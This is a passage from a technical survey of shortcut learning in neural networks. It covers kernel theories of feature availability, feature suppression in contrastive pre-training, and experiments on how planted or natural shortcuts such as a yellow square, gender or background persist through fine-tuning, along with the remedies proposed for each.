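K(x, x′) = Σ_i (∂f(x)/∂w_i)(∂f(x′)/∂w_i)

A small gradient step on x′ changes the network's output on x by an amount proportional to the kernel K(x, x′) times the error on x′. If the kernel is large for any two catalogue photographs with the same backing paper, correcting the network's output on one boot also changes its output on everything else photographed on that paper.

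On a training set, the kernel is a matrix with one row and one column per example. Its eigenvectors are patterns of labels across the examples, and each has an eigenvalue λ_i that sets how quickly the network learns it. With squared error and a fixed kernel, the remaining error along an eigenvector after time t is proportional to e^(−ηλ_i t), where η is the learning rate. If the paper had an eigenvalue of 10 and the outline an eigenvalue of 1, 63% of the initial error along the outline would remain when the error along the paper had fallen to 1% of its initial value. An eigenfunction is the equivalent of an eigenvector for a continuous distribution of inputs.

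Hermann and colleagues used this kernel to study how predictivity and availability interact in a very wide two-layer network. Let a₁ and a₂ be the amplifications of two features, and μ₁ and μ₂ the distances of their class averages from zero. They prove that a linear network is unbiased. In a network with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, the direction of the bias is the sign of

(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)(a₁ − a₂)

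where a positive sign means a bias towards the more available feature. If the two features are equally predictive, the sign is always positive. If the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut one of 0.7, their values of μ are 1.28 and 0.52, so the bias favours the shortcut once its amplification is more than about 2.4 times the core feature's.

The formula predicts the direction of the bias but doesn't reliably predict its size. Hermann and colleagues measure how sensitive the network's predictions are to each feature's amplification, and the two sensitivities are identical up to the eighth derivative. The derivation also replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that each class has very little spread. This is awkward for a theory about predictivity, because with so little spread both features would be almost perfectly predictive.

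### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* drops the assumption of small spread and finds that even linear networks can favour shortcuts. The data form clusters, and most examples are in clusters where the shortcut agrees with the label. The paper shows that directions towards the larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them first.

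The larger clusters also have more influence after training is complete. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and one unit from the origin, the weight on the direction of cluster k has size

π_k / (V + π_k)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data and V is the variance within clusters. Take a large cluster with 47.5% of the data and a small one with 2.5%. If V is 0.1, their weights are 0.83 and 0.20. If V is zero, both weights are 1 and the size of the cluster no longer matters. This explains why Hermann and colleagues' assumption could hide an effect in linear networks, although they were also varying amplification and not the sizes of groups.

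The paper also tests the explanation that networks learn shortcuts because the usual classification loss tends to maximise the margin, the distance between examples and the decision boundary. Penalising large outputs counteracts this tendency, but as the penalty grows, the solution approaches that of squared-error training, which still favours the larger clusters.

For real networks, the paper defines the availability of a set of labels g as

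gᵀKg / (‖g‖²‖K‖)

which is high if g lines up with the eigenvectors that have large eigenvalues. In handwritten digits with a patch in the corner, the availability of the patch label rose as the researchers enlarged the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels. In Waterbirds and CelebA, a shortcut label was more available than the true label to a pre-trained ResNet-18. The researchers built that label from the network's own predictions, so it is not an independent measure of the background or of gender.

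An experimenter can't apply this score directly to the half-image source data, because the pattern and the photograph always indicate the same class there and so give the same g and the same availability. The experimenter can instead compute the kernel on images that pair photographs with random patterns, and score the two sets of labels separately. Classes should also be equal in size. On a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds, an untrained ResNet-18 first learned to call every bird a landbird, the more common class. The background label had lower availability than the true label in this case, yet the network's final predictions followed the background more closely.

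### The pre-training check on dogs and cats

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* includes a small test of how pre-training changes availability. The task is to tell dogs from cats, and 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs in the training photographs are dark. The shortcut label puts dark cats in one class and everything else in the other, so it is wrong only for light cats. The researchers trained one ResNet-18 from random weights and another from ImageNet weights, and measured availability on 500 training images.

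For the network that started from random weights, the shortcut label was more available than the true label early and late in training, and its test predictions depended on the shortcut. For the network that started from ImageNet weights, the true label was more available throughout, and its predictions depended more on it. The data and architecture were the same, so the difference came from the starting weights.

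ImageNet already contains photographs of dogs and cats, as the paper points out. The pre-trained network had in effect already been trained on the task using images without the colour shortcut, so the result does not show that pre-training generally protects against shortcuts. Pre-training on a source with a strong shortcut could plausibly make that shortcut more available in later training. Marty and colleagues' theory suggests the same mechanism, since the weights already contain part of the description of any rule the network learned before, so learning that rule again requires less additional description. Starting a semi-synthetic experiment from ImageNet weights would therefore change the availability of the photograph before the source task began.

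### What a fixed kernel leaves out

The kernel is exactly constant only in the limit of infinitely wide networks with suitably scaled weights, which is called the lazy regime. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the result a fixed-feature theory and notes that hidden features change substantially outside this regime. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a frozen kernel "cannot be the crux of deep learning" because nothing that happens inside the network during training can affect it. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025), by contrast, argues that one can define features that do evolve in the lazy regime, though it accepts that the hidden layer of a one-hidden-layer network stays random and fixed.

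This is a serious problem for a theory of transfer. Ingrosso, Pacelli and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical mechanics of transfer learning in fully-connected networks in the proportional limit*, point out that if the statistics of the weights do not change during source training, there are no learned features to pass on to the target. For a network with one hidden layer, 800 source examples and 100 target examples, they calculated that transfer improved performance by less than 2% when the layer had about ten times as many units as source examples. The dogs-and-cats result is also evidence against a fixed kernel, because ImageNet training changed which label was more available. It supports measuring a real network's kernel at several points in training rather than assuming that the kernel stays as it was at the start.

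Some solvable models allow transfer. Ingrosso and colleagues let the network's width and the number of examples grow together, and find that the benefit of transfer depends on a second kernel that measures how related the source and target are. Gerace, Saglietti and colleagues (2022), in *Probing transfer learning with a model of synthetic correlated datasets*, freeze a learned feature extractor and vary how many of the features that generate the source data also generate the target data. Their model can reproduce cases in which transfer does harm, but all its hidden features contribute to the label together, so the network never has a choice between two features that each solve the source task alone. There appears to be no solved model that combines such a choice, a preference for one of the features, and a target task. Liu and colleagues' model has the choice without the preference, and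 the theories of availability, which do predict a preference, have no target task.

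## Comparing supervised and self-supervised pre-training

The experiments so far used labels in source training, which put little pressure on the network to learn features that were not needed to predict those labels. Self-supervised learning trains the feature extractor without labels, on a task made from the images. This task favors different features, so a cue that dominates supervised training may hardly affect self-supervised training, or vice versa.

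### What contrastive learning rewards

Most of the relevant experiments use contrastive learning, and in particular a method called SimCLR. It makes two altered copies, or views, of every image in a batch, usually by cropping the image at random and changing its colours. For each view, the network has to pick out the other view of the same image from all the views in the batch. If the view's output vector is z, its partner's is z⁺ and the others' are z₁ to z_m, the loss is

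−log [ e^(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / (e^(s(z, z⁺)/τ) + Σ_i e^(s(z, z_i)/τ)) ]

where s is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and τ is a setting called the temperature. At a low temperature, the loss depends mainly on the wrong candidates that most resemble the right one.

A feature reduces this loss if both views of an image share it and other images differ in it. In the catalogue, the colour of the backing paper would rule out about nine-tenths of the wrong candidates, unless the random colour changes disguised it. The network would still need another feature, such as the outline, to tell apart photographs on the same paper. But if the studio had printed a unique barcode all over each photograph, the network could identify every image from the barcode alone and bring the loss close to its minimum without detecting outlines.

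### Half-images with a feature the labels ignore

The side-by-side dataset in *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance* tests whether a network learns a feature that its labels don't depend on. The five common classes have 5,000 images each, in which the left half determines the label and the right half is random. The five rare classes have only 10 images each, in which the right half determines the label.

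The researchers trained one ResNet-50 on this dataset with labels and another with SimCLR, without random flips. They then froze each extractor and trained a linear head to distinguish the five rare classes, using 25,000 images from those classes. The heads scored 70.1% with the SimCLR features and 44.3% with the supervised features, compared with 20% for guessing. A third extractor, trained with labels on the 50 rare images alone, gave 36.5%, about the same as an extractor with random weights.

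Adding the common images to supervised training therefore improved the result by only about 8 percentage points. SimCLR learned far more from the same images. The head had 5,000 images per class to train on, so the scores do not show how well either extractor would work for a target task with few examples. Attribution maps were consistent with the scores, showing that the supervised network responded mostly to the left halves and the SimCLR network to both.

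In the upper-lower dataset AB, the two halves are alternative ways to solve the source task, but in the side-by-side dataset they are not. The side-by-side result therefore shows that contrastive learning can learn a feature unrelated to the common labels, but not that it would resist a strong shortcut.

According to the researchers, this happens because labels give a network no reason to learn from the right halves. Labels may also train the network to ignore those halves. If the random halves come evenly from all ten classes, 40% of them show an object from the wrong common class, and a network that responded to that object would make mistakes. Repeating the experiment with only rare-class objects on the right would remove most of this conflict and show how much it matters.

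### The two-direction theorem

The same researchers prove a similar difference for a simple linear model. Each input is a list of d numbers, and e₁ and e₂ are two directions at right angles. The three classes are

- common class 1: x = e₁ − q·t·e₂ + ρξ
- common class 2: x = −e₁ − q·t·e₂ + ρξ
- rare class 3: x = e₂ + ρξ

where q is 0 or 1 at random, ξ is Gaussian noise in every direction, t = d^(1/5) and ρ = d^(−1/5). The direction e₁ separates the two common classes. The direction e₂ varies a great deal within both of them but does not help to tell them apart, and it is the feature that identifies the rare class.

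The supervised learner is a two-layer linear network with the smallest weights that still classify every training example by a fixed margin. The self-supervised learner is a linear map trained to make the outputs for two noisy copies of an input agree, with a penalty on its size. The theorem assumes many common examples and at most d^(1/5) rare ones. With high probability, the supervised features have a total squared overlap with e₂ of at most order d^(−1/10). The self-supervised features contain nearly all of e₂, with an error of at most order d^(−1/5).

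For example, if d = 100,000, then t = 10, ρ = 0.1 and there can be 10 rare examples. A weight vector that recognises the rare class by e₂ alone needs a squared length of about 1, while one that memorises the noise in those 10 examples needs only about 0.01. The smallest-weight solution therefore memorises the noise. Joint training can memorise its target examples for the same reason in the model of Liu and colleagues.

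The self-supervised learner keeps the directions in which the inputs have the largest average square. That average is about 50 for e₂, 1 for e₁ and 0.01 for a typical noise direction. The theorem thus covers a case in which the transferable feature is also the most prominent one in the data. A learner that keeps m features would drop e₂ if m other directions had larger averages, however useful e₂ might be for a later task. The supervised bound tightens slowly as d grows, and d^(−1/10) is still 0.32 at the value of d used here.

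Tests on ordinary photographs support the same conclusion, though the effect of imbalance is small. The researchers pre-trained networks on about 116,000 ImageNet images and fine-tuned them to classify birds, cars, aircraft and pets. Making the source classes very unequal in size reduced average target accuracy from 76.6% to 75.5% after supervised pre-training, and from 80.3% to 80.2% after MoCo v2, another contrastive method. Using only 14,000 images, in equal classes, reduced accuracy much more, to 59.1% after supervised pre-training and 77.0% after MoCo v2.

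### When an easy feature suppresses a harder one

Contrastive learning can also drop a feature that supervised training keeps. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built three datasets to study this effect, which they call feature suppression.

The first dataset places an MNIST digit on each ImageNet photograph, repeated at nine fixed positions before the random cropping and recolouring. The experimenters varied the number of different digit images used in training. As this number rises, fewer photographs share the same digit image, until the digit almost uniquely identifies its photograph. With more digit images, a linear head on SimCLR features became better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising the ImageNet objects. A network trained with ImageNet labels was hardly affected, as one would expect, because the digits were unrelated to those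 labels.

Each image in the second dataset has two digits on a blank canvas of 112 by 112 pixels. One digit is always 20 pixels wide, while the other ranges from 20 to 80. Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on these images and then tested how well a linear head could recognise the small digit on its own. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Width of the other digit | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
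|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | 97.8 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 74.5 | 39.9 |
| SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | 98.7 | 98.3 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 19.8 | 20.3 |
| Untrained network | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 |

At the higher temperature, most of the loss happens between widths of 50 and 60 pixels, so an experiment with only two or three sizes could miss the transition. Accuracy on the larger digit stayed at 97.7% or higher throughout. The larger digit probably has an advantage because two random crops are more likely to share part of a large digit than part of a small one. SimCLR features still reached about 99% when Chen and colleagues trained on canvases with eight digits of equal size, so the number of objects did not cause the loss. The training labels probably covered both digits, which would make the supervised scores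 less surprising.

The third dataset gives the experimenter the most control. It adds channels to each image that encode a random binary number, which is the same at every pixel. Cropping and recolouring do not change these channels, so both views of an image share the number. The paper gives the number's range as 1 to log₂(n) for n binary channels, but n channels can hold 2ⁿ values, and the experimenters presumably used all of them.

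A few such bits ruined the features. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits made the network ignore the photograph completely. Larger batches, other contrastive losses and a memory of earlier images did not prevent this. The network can ignore the photograph because the number alone is enough to find nearly every partner. Ten bits give 1,024 possible values, so in a batch of 1,024 images, each image shares its number with only about one other. To keep the task equally hard, the batch would have to double with each extra bit, reaching more than a billion images at 30 bits.

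The added bits had much less effect on a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder that stored only the random number would reconstruct the extra channels perfectly and the picture very badly.

### Why the contrastive loss permits suppression

In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) prove that a network can suppress features even when it is optimised perfectly. They assume that each image has several independent features, each spread evenly over a sphere, and that the number of wrong candidates is unlimited. A network that outputs only one of these features then reaches the lowest possible loss, because it matches partners exactly and spreads different images evenly. Therefore, for any feature, some optimal networks encode it and others discard it. This resembles the supervised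 model of Liu and colleagues, in which any one of k inputs is enough to solve the source task.

A second result is that every optimal network suppresses a feature if an image, its partner and all the wrong candidates have the same value of it. In the catalogue, comparing boots on red paper only with other objects on red paper would force the network to use something other than paper colour to find the partner, and it would stop encoding paper colour.

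Robinson and colleagues found this trade-off using Hermann and Lampinen's pictures of coloured, textured shapes. They made the comparisons harder by lowering the temperature or by choosing wrong candidates that resembled the image. With easy comparisons, the network encoded colour well but shape and texture poorly, and hard comparisons reversed this. They also put MNIST digits on photographs from STL-10, a collection with ten classes of object. When the comparisons were too easy, a linear head recognised the objects less well after training than before it.

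Among 33 networks trained on the coloured shapes, those with lower contrastive loss made fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. Among seven networks trained on the digits and photographs, those with lower loss likewise recognised digits better and objects worse. An experimenter who picks the network with the lowest source loss may therefore pick the one that relies most on the shortcut.

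### Which features survive each kind of training

The results are consistent with the idea that a network keeps a feature only if it still helps after the network has learned the easier ones. The feature has to help predict the label in supervised training, and help identify the image in contrastive training. The random right half of a common image doesn't help predict the label, but it does help identify the image because it varies from image to image. The left half is the same size and kind of picture, so neither half makes the other unnecessary. A small digit adds little once the network can identify the image from the large digit beside it, and a photograph adds little once the network can use the 15 random bits added to it.

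Each dominoes image stacks a digit on a photograph of a car or a truck, and both halves predict the supervised label. *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (2022) trained feature extractors on these images, then fitted new linear heads to data in which the digit and vehicle no longer had their usual pairing. The table compares its result with two of the earlier ones.

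| Dataset | Feature tested | Supervised | Self-supervised | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side halves | object in the right half | 44.3% | 70.1% | 20% |
| Dominoes | photograph | 51.5% | 86.1% | 50% |
| Digits 20 and 80 pixels wide | small digit | 99.0% | 20.3% (τ = 0.2) | 10% |

An autoencoder reached 79.9% accuracy on the domino photographs. Dominoes are the closest of these three designs to the upper-lower dataset, which gives some reason to expect self-supervised pre-training to do better there too. But the advantage is sensitive to the layout. *Learning the Unlearned* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) paired CIFAR-10 photographs with MNIST digits at random and added the digit as a fourth channel. SimCLR features then gave between 10% and 29% accuracy on the photographs, depending on the temperature, compared with 10% for guessing. A crop of a stacked image can cut off the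 digit and leave only the photograph, whereas a fourth channel appears in every crop. That may account for much of the difference, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

This affects how to adapt the upper-lower dataset for a contrastive test. The pattern's average brightness has only ten levels, so in a batch of 1,024 images, about 100 others share each image's level. Brightness is therefore a much weaker shortcut for SimCLR than for a supervised network. But the pattern is also random noise, drawn separately for each image, and two overlapping crops of one image contain the same noise, which SimCLR could use like the barcode. Drawing fresh noise for every view would leave only the class information in the pattern, which is what the supervised network uses. A fair comparison needs to measure both how well the shortcut predicts the label and how well it identifies an individual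 image.

### Remedies and their measured effects

The usual remedy is to choose alterations that destroy the unwanted feature, such as random colour changes when that feature is colour. This works when the experimenter knows the shortcut and can alter it without harming the useful feature. In a semi-synthetic test it can defeat the purpose, because a shortcut that the alterations remove no longer competes with the useful feature.

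Robinson and colleagues propose implicit feature modification, which makes each comparison harder without changing the images. It subtracts a small amount ε from an image's similarity to its partner and adds ε to its similarity to every wrong candidate. They train on the average of the modified loss and the ordinary one. On the coloured shapes, colour, shape and texture all became easier to decode. On the photographs with added digits, object recognition improved only slightly. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1%.

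The change is equivalent to multiplying the weight of each wrong candidate by e^(2ε/τ), which is about 1.5 for ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.5. That may be too little when a shortcut already separates an image from every wrong candidate. On Zhang and colleagues' four-channel images, implicit feature modification scored 11% on the photographs, compared with 29% for ordinary SimCLR.

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, multistage contrastive learning, starts by training a network normally and grouping the images by the similarity of their output vectors, so that images with the same dominant feature fall into the same group. It then trains another network that compares each image only with others in its group, which makes the dominant feature useless for telling them apart. After further rounds, it joins the output vectors of all the networks to keep the features learned in early rounds. The groups shrink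 with every round, so the number of images limits the number of rounds.

Three rounds of the multistage method raised accuracy on the four-channel photographs from 29% to 87%, while accuracy on the digits stayed at 98% to 99%. Feature dropout, which disrupts the input features the network currently uses, reached 78% on the photographs but reduced digit accuracy to 86%. The comparison favored the multistage method, which trained for three rounds of 200 passes, while SimCLR and feature dropout trained for a single round. Its output vector was also three times as long. Zhang and Bottou's joined networks show that combining the outputs of several networks into a longer vector can help by itself. However, in a separate run with smaller steps, the network from one late round switched abruptly from digits to photographs, which extra length cannot explain.

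Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They tested it on pairs of images that CLIP represents almost identically despite a visible difference, such as which direction a rabbit faces. Average accuracy rose from 20.0% to 32.6%. Judging by the scores, there were probably 15 test items for each of nine visual attributes, so this would be a rise from 27 to 44 correct out of 135. Accuracy on orientation fell from 4 correct items to 1.

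Another approach replaces the contrastive task with one that is harder to solve with a shortcut. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put a different random patch on each image, covering a ninth of its area, and tested linear heads on three kinds of features. Its method trains the extractor until the code for one view contains all the information in that view about the other. A masked autoencoder learns by filling in hidden parts of an image. The table gives accuracy on STL-10, with clean-image figures calculated from the reported changes.

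| Method | Clean images | Images with a random patch |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 70.2% | 10.0% |
| Masked autoencoder | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| Zero-flow encoder | 49.8% | 52.2% |

The patch reduced SimCLR to chance level but barely affected the masked autoencoder or the zero-flow encoder. On clean images, however, SimCLR led by about 15 points or more, so the best choice depends on whether the source data contain such a shortcut. The masked autoencoder also used a different architecture from the other two. When Wang and colleagues reconstructed images from the codes, the codes from SimCLR and the zero-flow encoder had both kept the patch, but only those from the zero-flow encoder had also kept much of the rest of the image.

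Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, change the loss to reward a large spread between images relative to the spread between views of one image, measured across all directions of the output together. In one reported run with two classes, on artificial data with two informative inputs and 16 noise inputs, a simple classifier scored 85.3% on the new features and 58.0% on SimCLR's. By the formulas for the data, however, the sign of the first input alone would classify about 91% correctly, so the new features had also lost useful information. In a transfer test on 24 leukaemia patients, the new method diagnosed 75% correctly and SimCLR 67%, a difference of two patients.

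Restructuring the source data may restore a suppressed feature when adding more data does not. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) reports suppression in a network that matches sounds with text and was trained on a large, ordinary collection with no inserted shortcut. Adding recordings whose descriptions mentioned the suppressed attribute did not restore it, but restructuring the collection did. This fits Robinson and colleagues' second result, since extra descriptions help little if the network can still tell the examples apart by an easier feature.

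## Comparing ways of adapting the pre-trained network

The simplest choice in adapting a pre-trained network is whether to freeze the feature extractor or fine-tune every layer. The better option depends on which dataset contains the shortcut. Freezing preserves the network's reliance on a shortcut from the source data, but if the shortcut is in the target data, freezing protects the pre-trained features that compete with it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) similarly distinguishes between biases from pre-training and biases from fine-tuning in language models.

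Suppose the shop photographed all its boots on red paper, and the network learned to use the colour. The charity's snapshots contain no red paper, so the adapted network may do well on them, but it might still mistake a kettle for a boot if a volunteer photographed the kettle on a red tablecloth. This differs from the half-image experiment, where pre-training on the pattern left the network with few useful features. Here the network may have learned outlines well, and its inherited reliance on red matters only when red reappears.

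### Why fine-tuning can leave a shortcut in place

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, begin with a linear classifier that scores an input x as w·x, where w and x are lists of d numbers. They define a bias as a direction v for which |w·v| is large, so that adding v to an input changes the score a lot. Fine-tuning starts from the source weights w and takes gradient steps on the target examples. With the usual classification loss, the gradient for example x_i with label y_i is

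(σ(w·x_i) − y_i) x_i

where σ turns the score into a probability. The bracket is a single number, so the gradient is always a multiple of x_i. Every update is therefore a weighted sum of target examples, and w cannot change in any direction at right angles to all of them. Such directions always exist if there are fewer target examples than input numbers.

For example, let the first input number describe the outline (+1 for a boot, −1 for a kettle) and the second the amount of red in the background. Suppose source training gave these inputs weights of 1 and 3. Fine-tuning might raise the first weight to 2, but it leaves the second at 3 because the second number is 0 in every snapshot. A kettle on a red tablecloth then scores 2 × (−1) + 3 × 1 = 1, so the network classifies it as a boot.

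Weight decay would shrink the unused weight slowly. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay setting of 0.0005, 10,000 steps of plain gradient descent would leave it at 95% of its original value. The argument is only approximate for a deep network, because one weight helps detect many features. Training on snapshots without red paper could therefore change how the network responds to red paper, by an amount that can only be measured experimentally.

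### The yellow square on ImageNet

Salman and colleagues planted a shortcut in ImageNet by adding a yellow square to some of the images in its 118 dog classes. They borrowed the idea from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker hides a trigger in the training data and relabels the images that contain it. Salman and colleagues did not change the labels, so the square was an extra clue that an image showed a dog. They pre-trained a ResNet-18 on these images and adapted it to a range of target datasets that contained no squares.

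Their measure of inherited reliance is the attack success rate:

P(the network misclassifies x with the square added | it classifies x correctly without the square)

A square can also cause mistakes by hiding part of the object, so the error rate means little without a comparison. Salman and colleagues compared it with the rate for a network pre-trained on unaltered ImageNet, averaging each result over five runs. The rate includes all errors, so it does not show whether the square makes the network more likely to predict dogs.

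With a frozen extractor and a new head, the network pre-trained on squares was more sensitive to them on every target dataset. Full fine-tuning reduced this difference but did not remove it. The remaining difference may be partly specific to ResNet-18, which Salman and colleagues used for all their main experiments. When they adapted other architectures to CIFAR-10, the reliance on squares again transferred with a frozen extractor, but under full fine-tuning every other architecture seemed more robust than ResNet-18.

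Salman and colleagues also varied how many of the source images had a square. More squares made the source network more sensitive to them, as expected, but there was no clear trend after adaptation. Even a small share of altered images was enough to pass on the reliance. They conclude that the strength of the correlation between the square and the label does not affect the adapted network. That goes beyond what they tested, because the square appeared only on dogs at every setting, so they never varied how reliably it indicated a dog. Putting squares on some cats and trucks as well would test this.

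In a further experiment, the square was added to target training images at random across all classes, so that it no longer predicted the label. Full fine-tuning on these images removed the inherited reliance on the square, but training only a new head did not fully remove it. This is likely because the frozen extractor represents the square partly along the same directions as useful features, so a linear head cannot ignore the square completely without also losing some of the information in those features.

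### People, gender and tennis balls

Natural shortcuts are rarely as distinct as a yellow square, so Salman and colleagues selected photographs of everyday scenes from MS-COCO in which dogs appeared with people and cats did not. They trained one network on these images and a control network on images of cats and dogs without people. They then adapted both networks to 485 photographs of each animal without people. The network first trained on the biased images remained highly sensitive to people, whether they froze the extractor or fine-tuned every layer. The control source network was also slightly sensitive to people, although its training images contained none. Salman and colleagues suspect that other objects in the photographs were responsible.

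That target set contained no people, so it matches the linear argument. Their experiment with CelebA faces also included target sets in which the shortcut feature was present but unrelated to the label. The task was to tell old faces from young ones. The biased source had 4,000 old men, 1,000 young men, 4,000 young women and 1,000 old women, so guessing age from gender alone would be right 80% of the time. A control source had 2,500 of each. Every target set had 10,000 faces, with as many old as young faces for each gender it included. One contained only women, another was 80% women, and the third was half women.

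On all three target sets, the network from the biased source was more sensitive to gender than the control, even after full fine-tuning. (The main text says that one chart shows the equal split, but according to the appendix it shows the set with 80% women. The appendix reports the same pattern for the equal split.) Full fine-tuning on balanced data did correct the bias from the yellow square, but that result did not extend to gender. Gender is probably much harder for a network to unlearn than a small square because it affects the whole face, including hair and skin, which are also clues to age.

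Salman and colleagues also tested shortcuts that ImageNet already contains. An ordinary ImageNet network tends to classify an image as a tennis ball if it contains a yellow circle, and as a chain-link fence if it contains a chain-like pattern. CIFAR-10 has neither class. The researchers adapted ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10 and then overlaid the circle or the chain pattern on the test images. This heavily skewed the predictions towards particular CIFAR-10 classes, whether the extractor was frozen or fine-tuned. Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 still spread their predictions almost evenly. Results were similar for other target datasets, including ones of birds and aircraft.

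These cases show that a shortcut can transfer between tasks without being planted or exaggerated. The comparison is less controlled than in the planted experiments, though, because a pre-trained network differs from one trained from scratch in everything it learned from ImageNet. Pre-training another network on ImageNet without the tennis-ball and fence classes would isolate the effect of those classes.

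### Fine-tuning with a box on the photograph

Lubana and colleagues offer another explanation of why fine-tuning preserves shortcuts, based on the path between two networks. Let θ₁ be the weights before fine-tuning and θ₂ the weights afterwards. Each value of t between 0 and 1 gives an intermediate network with weights

(1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂

Two networks are linearly connected if, at every point on the straight line between their weights, the loss is no higher than a linear interpolation between their own losses. Earlier research found that fine-tuned networks usually remain linearly connected to the pre-trained network they started from. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks must rely on different features if no reordering of the units within their layers makes them linearly connected. Such reordering changes a network's weights but not the function it computes.

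Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the conjecture does not imply that connected networks rely on the same features. Their experiments are therefore the evidence for the claim that ordinary fine-tuning keeps a shortcut because the fine-tuned network stays connected to the original. At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned networks generally stayed connected and kept using the shortcut. At a large learning rate, they lost the connection and stopped using the shortcut, but they also lost most of the benefit of pre-training.

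The exception was a cue that had accompanied every source image. Even a small learning rate broke that connection, because the source network had learned nothing from the photographs and fine-tuning had no photographic features to reuse. To test whether a shortcut survives alongside useful features, an experimenter should therefore use a source dataset in which some images lack the cue.

Lubana and colleagues compared ways of adapting a pre-trained network using their CIFAR-10 photographs in which a box's position indicates the class. They pre-trained a ResNet-18 on 47,500 images, 60% to 90% of which had the box, then adapted it using the other 2,500 training images, all without a box. The table gives accuracy in per cent when 90% of the pre-training images had the box. A network that ignored the box would have equal scores in the first three columns and about 10 in the last.

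| Adaptation | No box | Matching box | Random box | Matching box, random photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 67.2 | 95.4 | 49.6 | 46.6 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.001 | 64.7 | 97.9 | 15.3 | 90.7 |
| New last layer | 59.3 | 70.7 | 24.6 | 40.7 |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 59.7 | 56.6 | 19.8 | 37.8 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 67.9 | 72.5 | 68.1 | 13.1 |
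| Trained from scratch on the 2,500 images | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 9.7 |

Fine-tuning beat training from scratch by about 20 points in the first column, but at the lower learning rate the network followed the box about 90% of the time when the photograph was random. At the higher rate, it relied on the box less after a source with 90% boxes than after one with 60%. The 60% source produced the network described earlier that scored only 23.6% with random boxes. A source with more boxes probably teaches the network less about photographs, so fine-tuning has to change more.

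The new last layer performed poorly here, but it was trained on 2,500 images that contained no boxes, so it had no examples from which to learn to ignore them. Kirichenko and colleagues successfully repaired networks with the same method, using data in which the shortcut was present but no longer matched the label. The comparison here therefore tests the method without the kind of data it was designed for.

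Connectivity-based fine-tuning, Lubana and colleagues' own method, forces the network away from its starting point. It minimises the sum of three terms.

- The first is the ordinary classification loss on the images without a cue.
- The barrier term picks a random point on the line between the current weights and the pre-trained weights, and pushes the loss there, on images with the cue, towards 1. This breaks the linear connection.
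- The invariance term reduces the distance between a class's average internal vector on images with the cue and its average on images without it.

In the table, the method kept the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning and made the network nearly insensitive to the box. It did less well on the CIFAR-100 version, whose cue combines colour and position. With cues in 90% of the source images, the adapted network scored 28.5% without a cue and 72.9% with a matching one, and it followed the cue 46.0% of the time when the photograph was random. The method therefore does not always produce the complete invariance that Lubana and colleagues describe.

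On CIFAR-10 with boxes in 60% of the source images, removing only the barrier term reduced the score with random boxes slightly, from 73.4% to 69.3%. On CIFAR-100, the same change reduced the score from 36.4% to 17.5%, so the barrier matters much more for the harder cue. The full method needs source images with the cue and target images without it, and someone who has only downloaded the network may not have the source images.

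### Changing the target data instead

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reach a more optimistic conclusion. They trained one ResNet-50 to classify CelebA faces by gender, and three control networks to detect other attributes, such as hats. They then fine-tuned all the layers of each network on 1,024 faces to recognise 11 further attributes. They measured bias as the gap between women and men in the false positive rate, which is how often the network predicts an attribute that a face lacks.

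The network pre-trained on gender ended up more biased than the most biased control for only four of the 11 attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. Pre-training on gender mattered more when gender predicted the attribute better in the target data, when the attribute was harder to learn than gender, and when there were fewer target images. The choice of starting network no longer mattered with about 512 target images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

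Wang and Russakovsky then tried to correct the bias by changing the target images. In one test, they fine-tuned MoCo, a publicly available self-supervised network, on 1,024 faces. Women made up 20% of the faces with bags under their eyes, and the researchers changed this share in the training data but not in the test data. The table gives the false-positive gap and the AUC, which is the probability that the network scores a random face with the attribute above a random face without it.

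| Women among training faces with the attribute | False-positive gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (as in the test data) | −0.46 | 0.88 |
| 30% | −0.27 | 0.88 |
| 40% | −0.05 | 0.85 |

Giving more weight to some of the existing faces is an alternative when new ones cannot be collected. Reweighting to 40% narrowed the gap to −0.17, with an AUC of 0.86. With only 128 target images, larger changes to the training data were needed.

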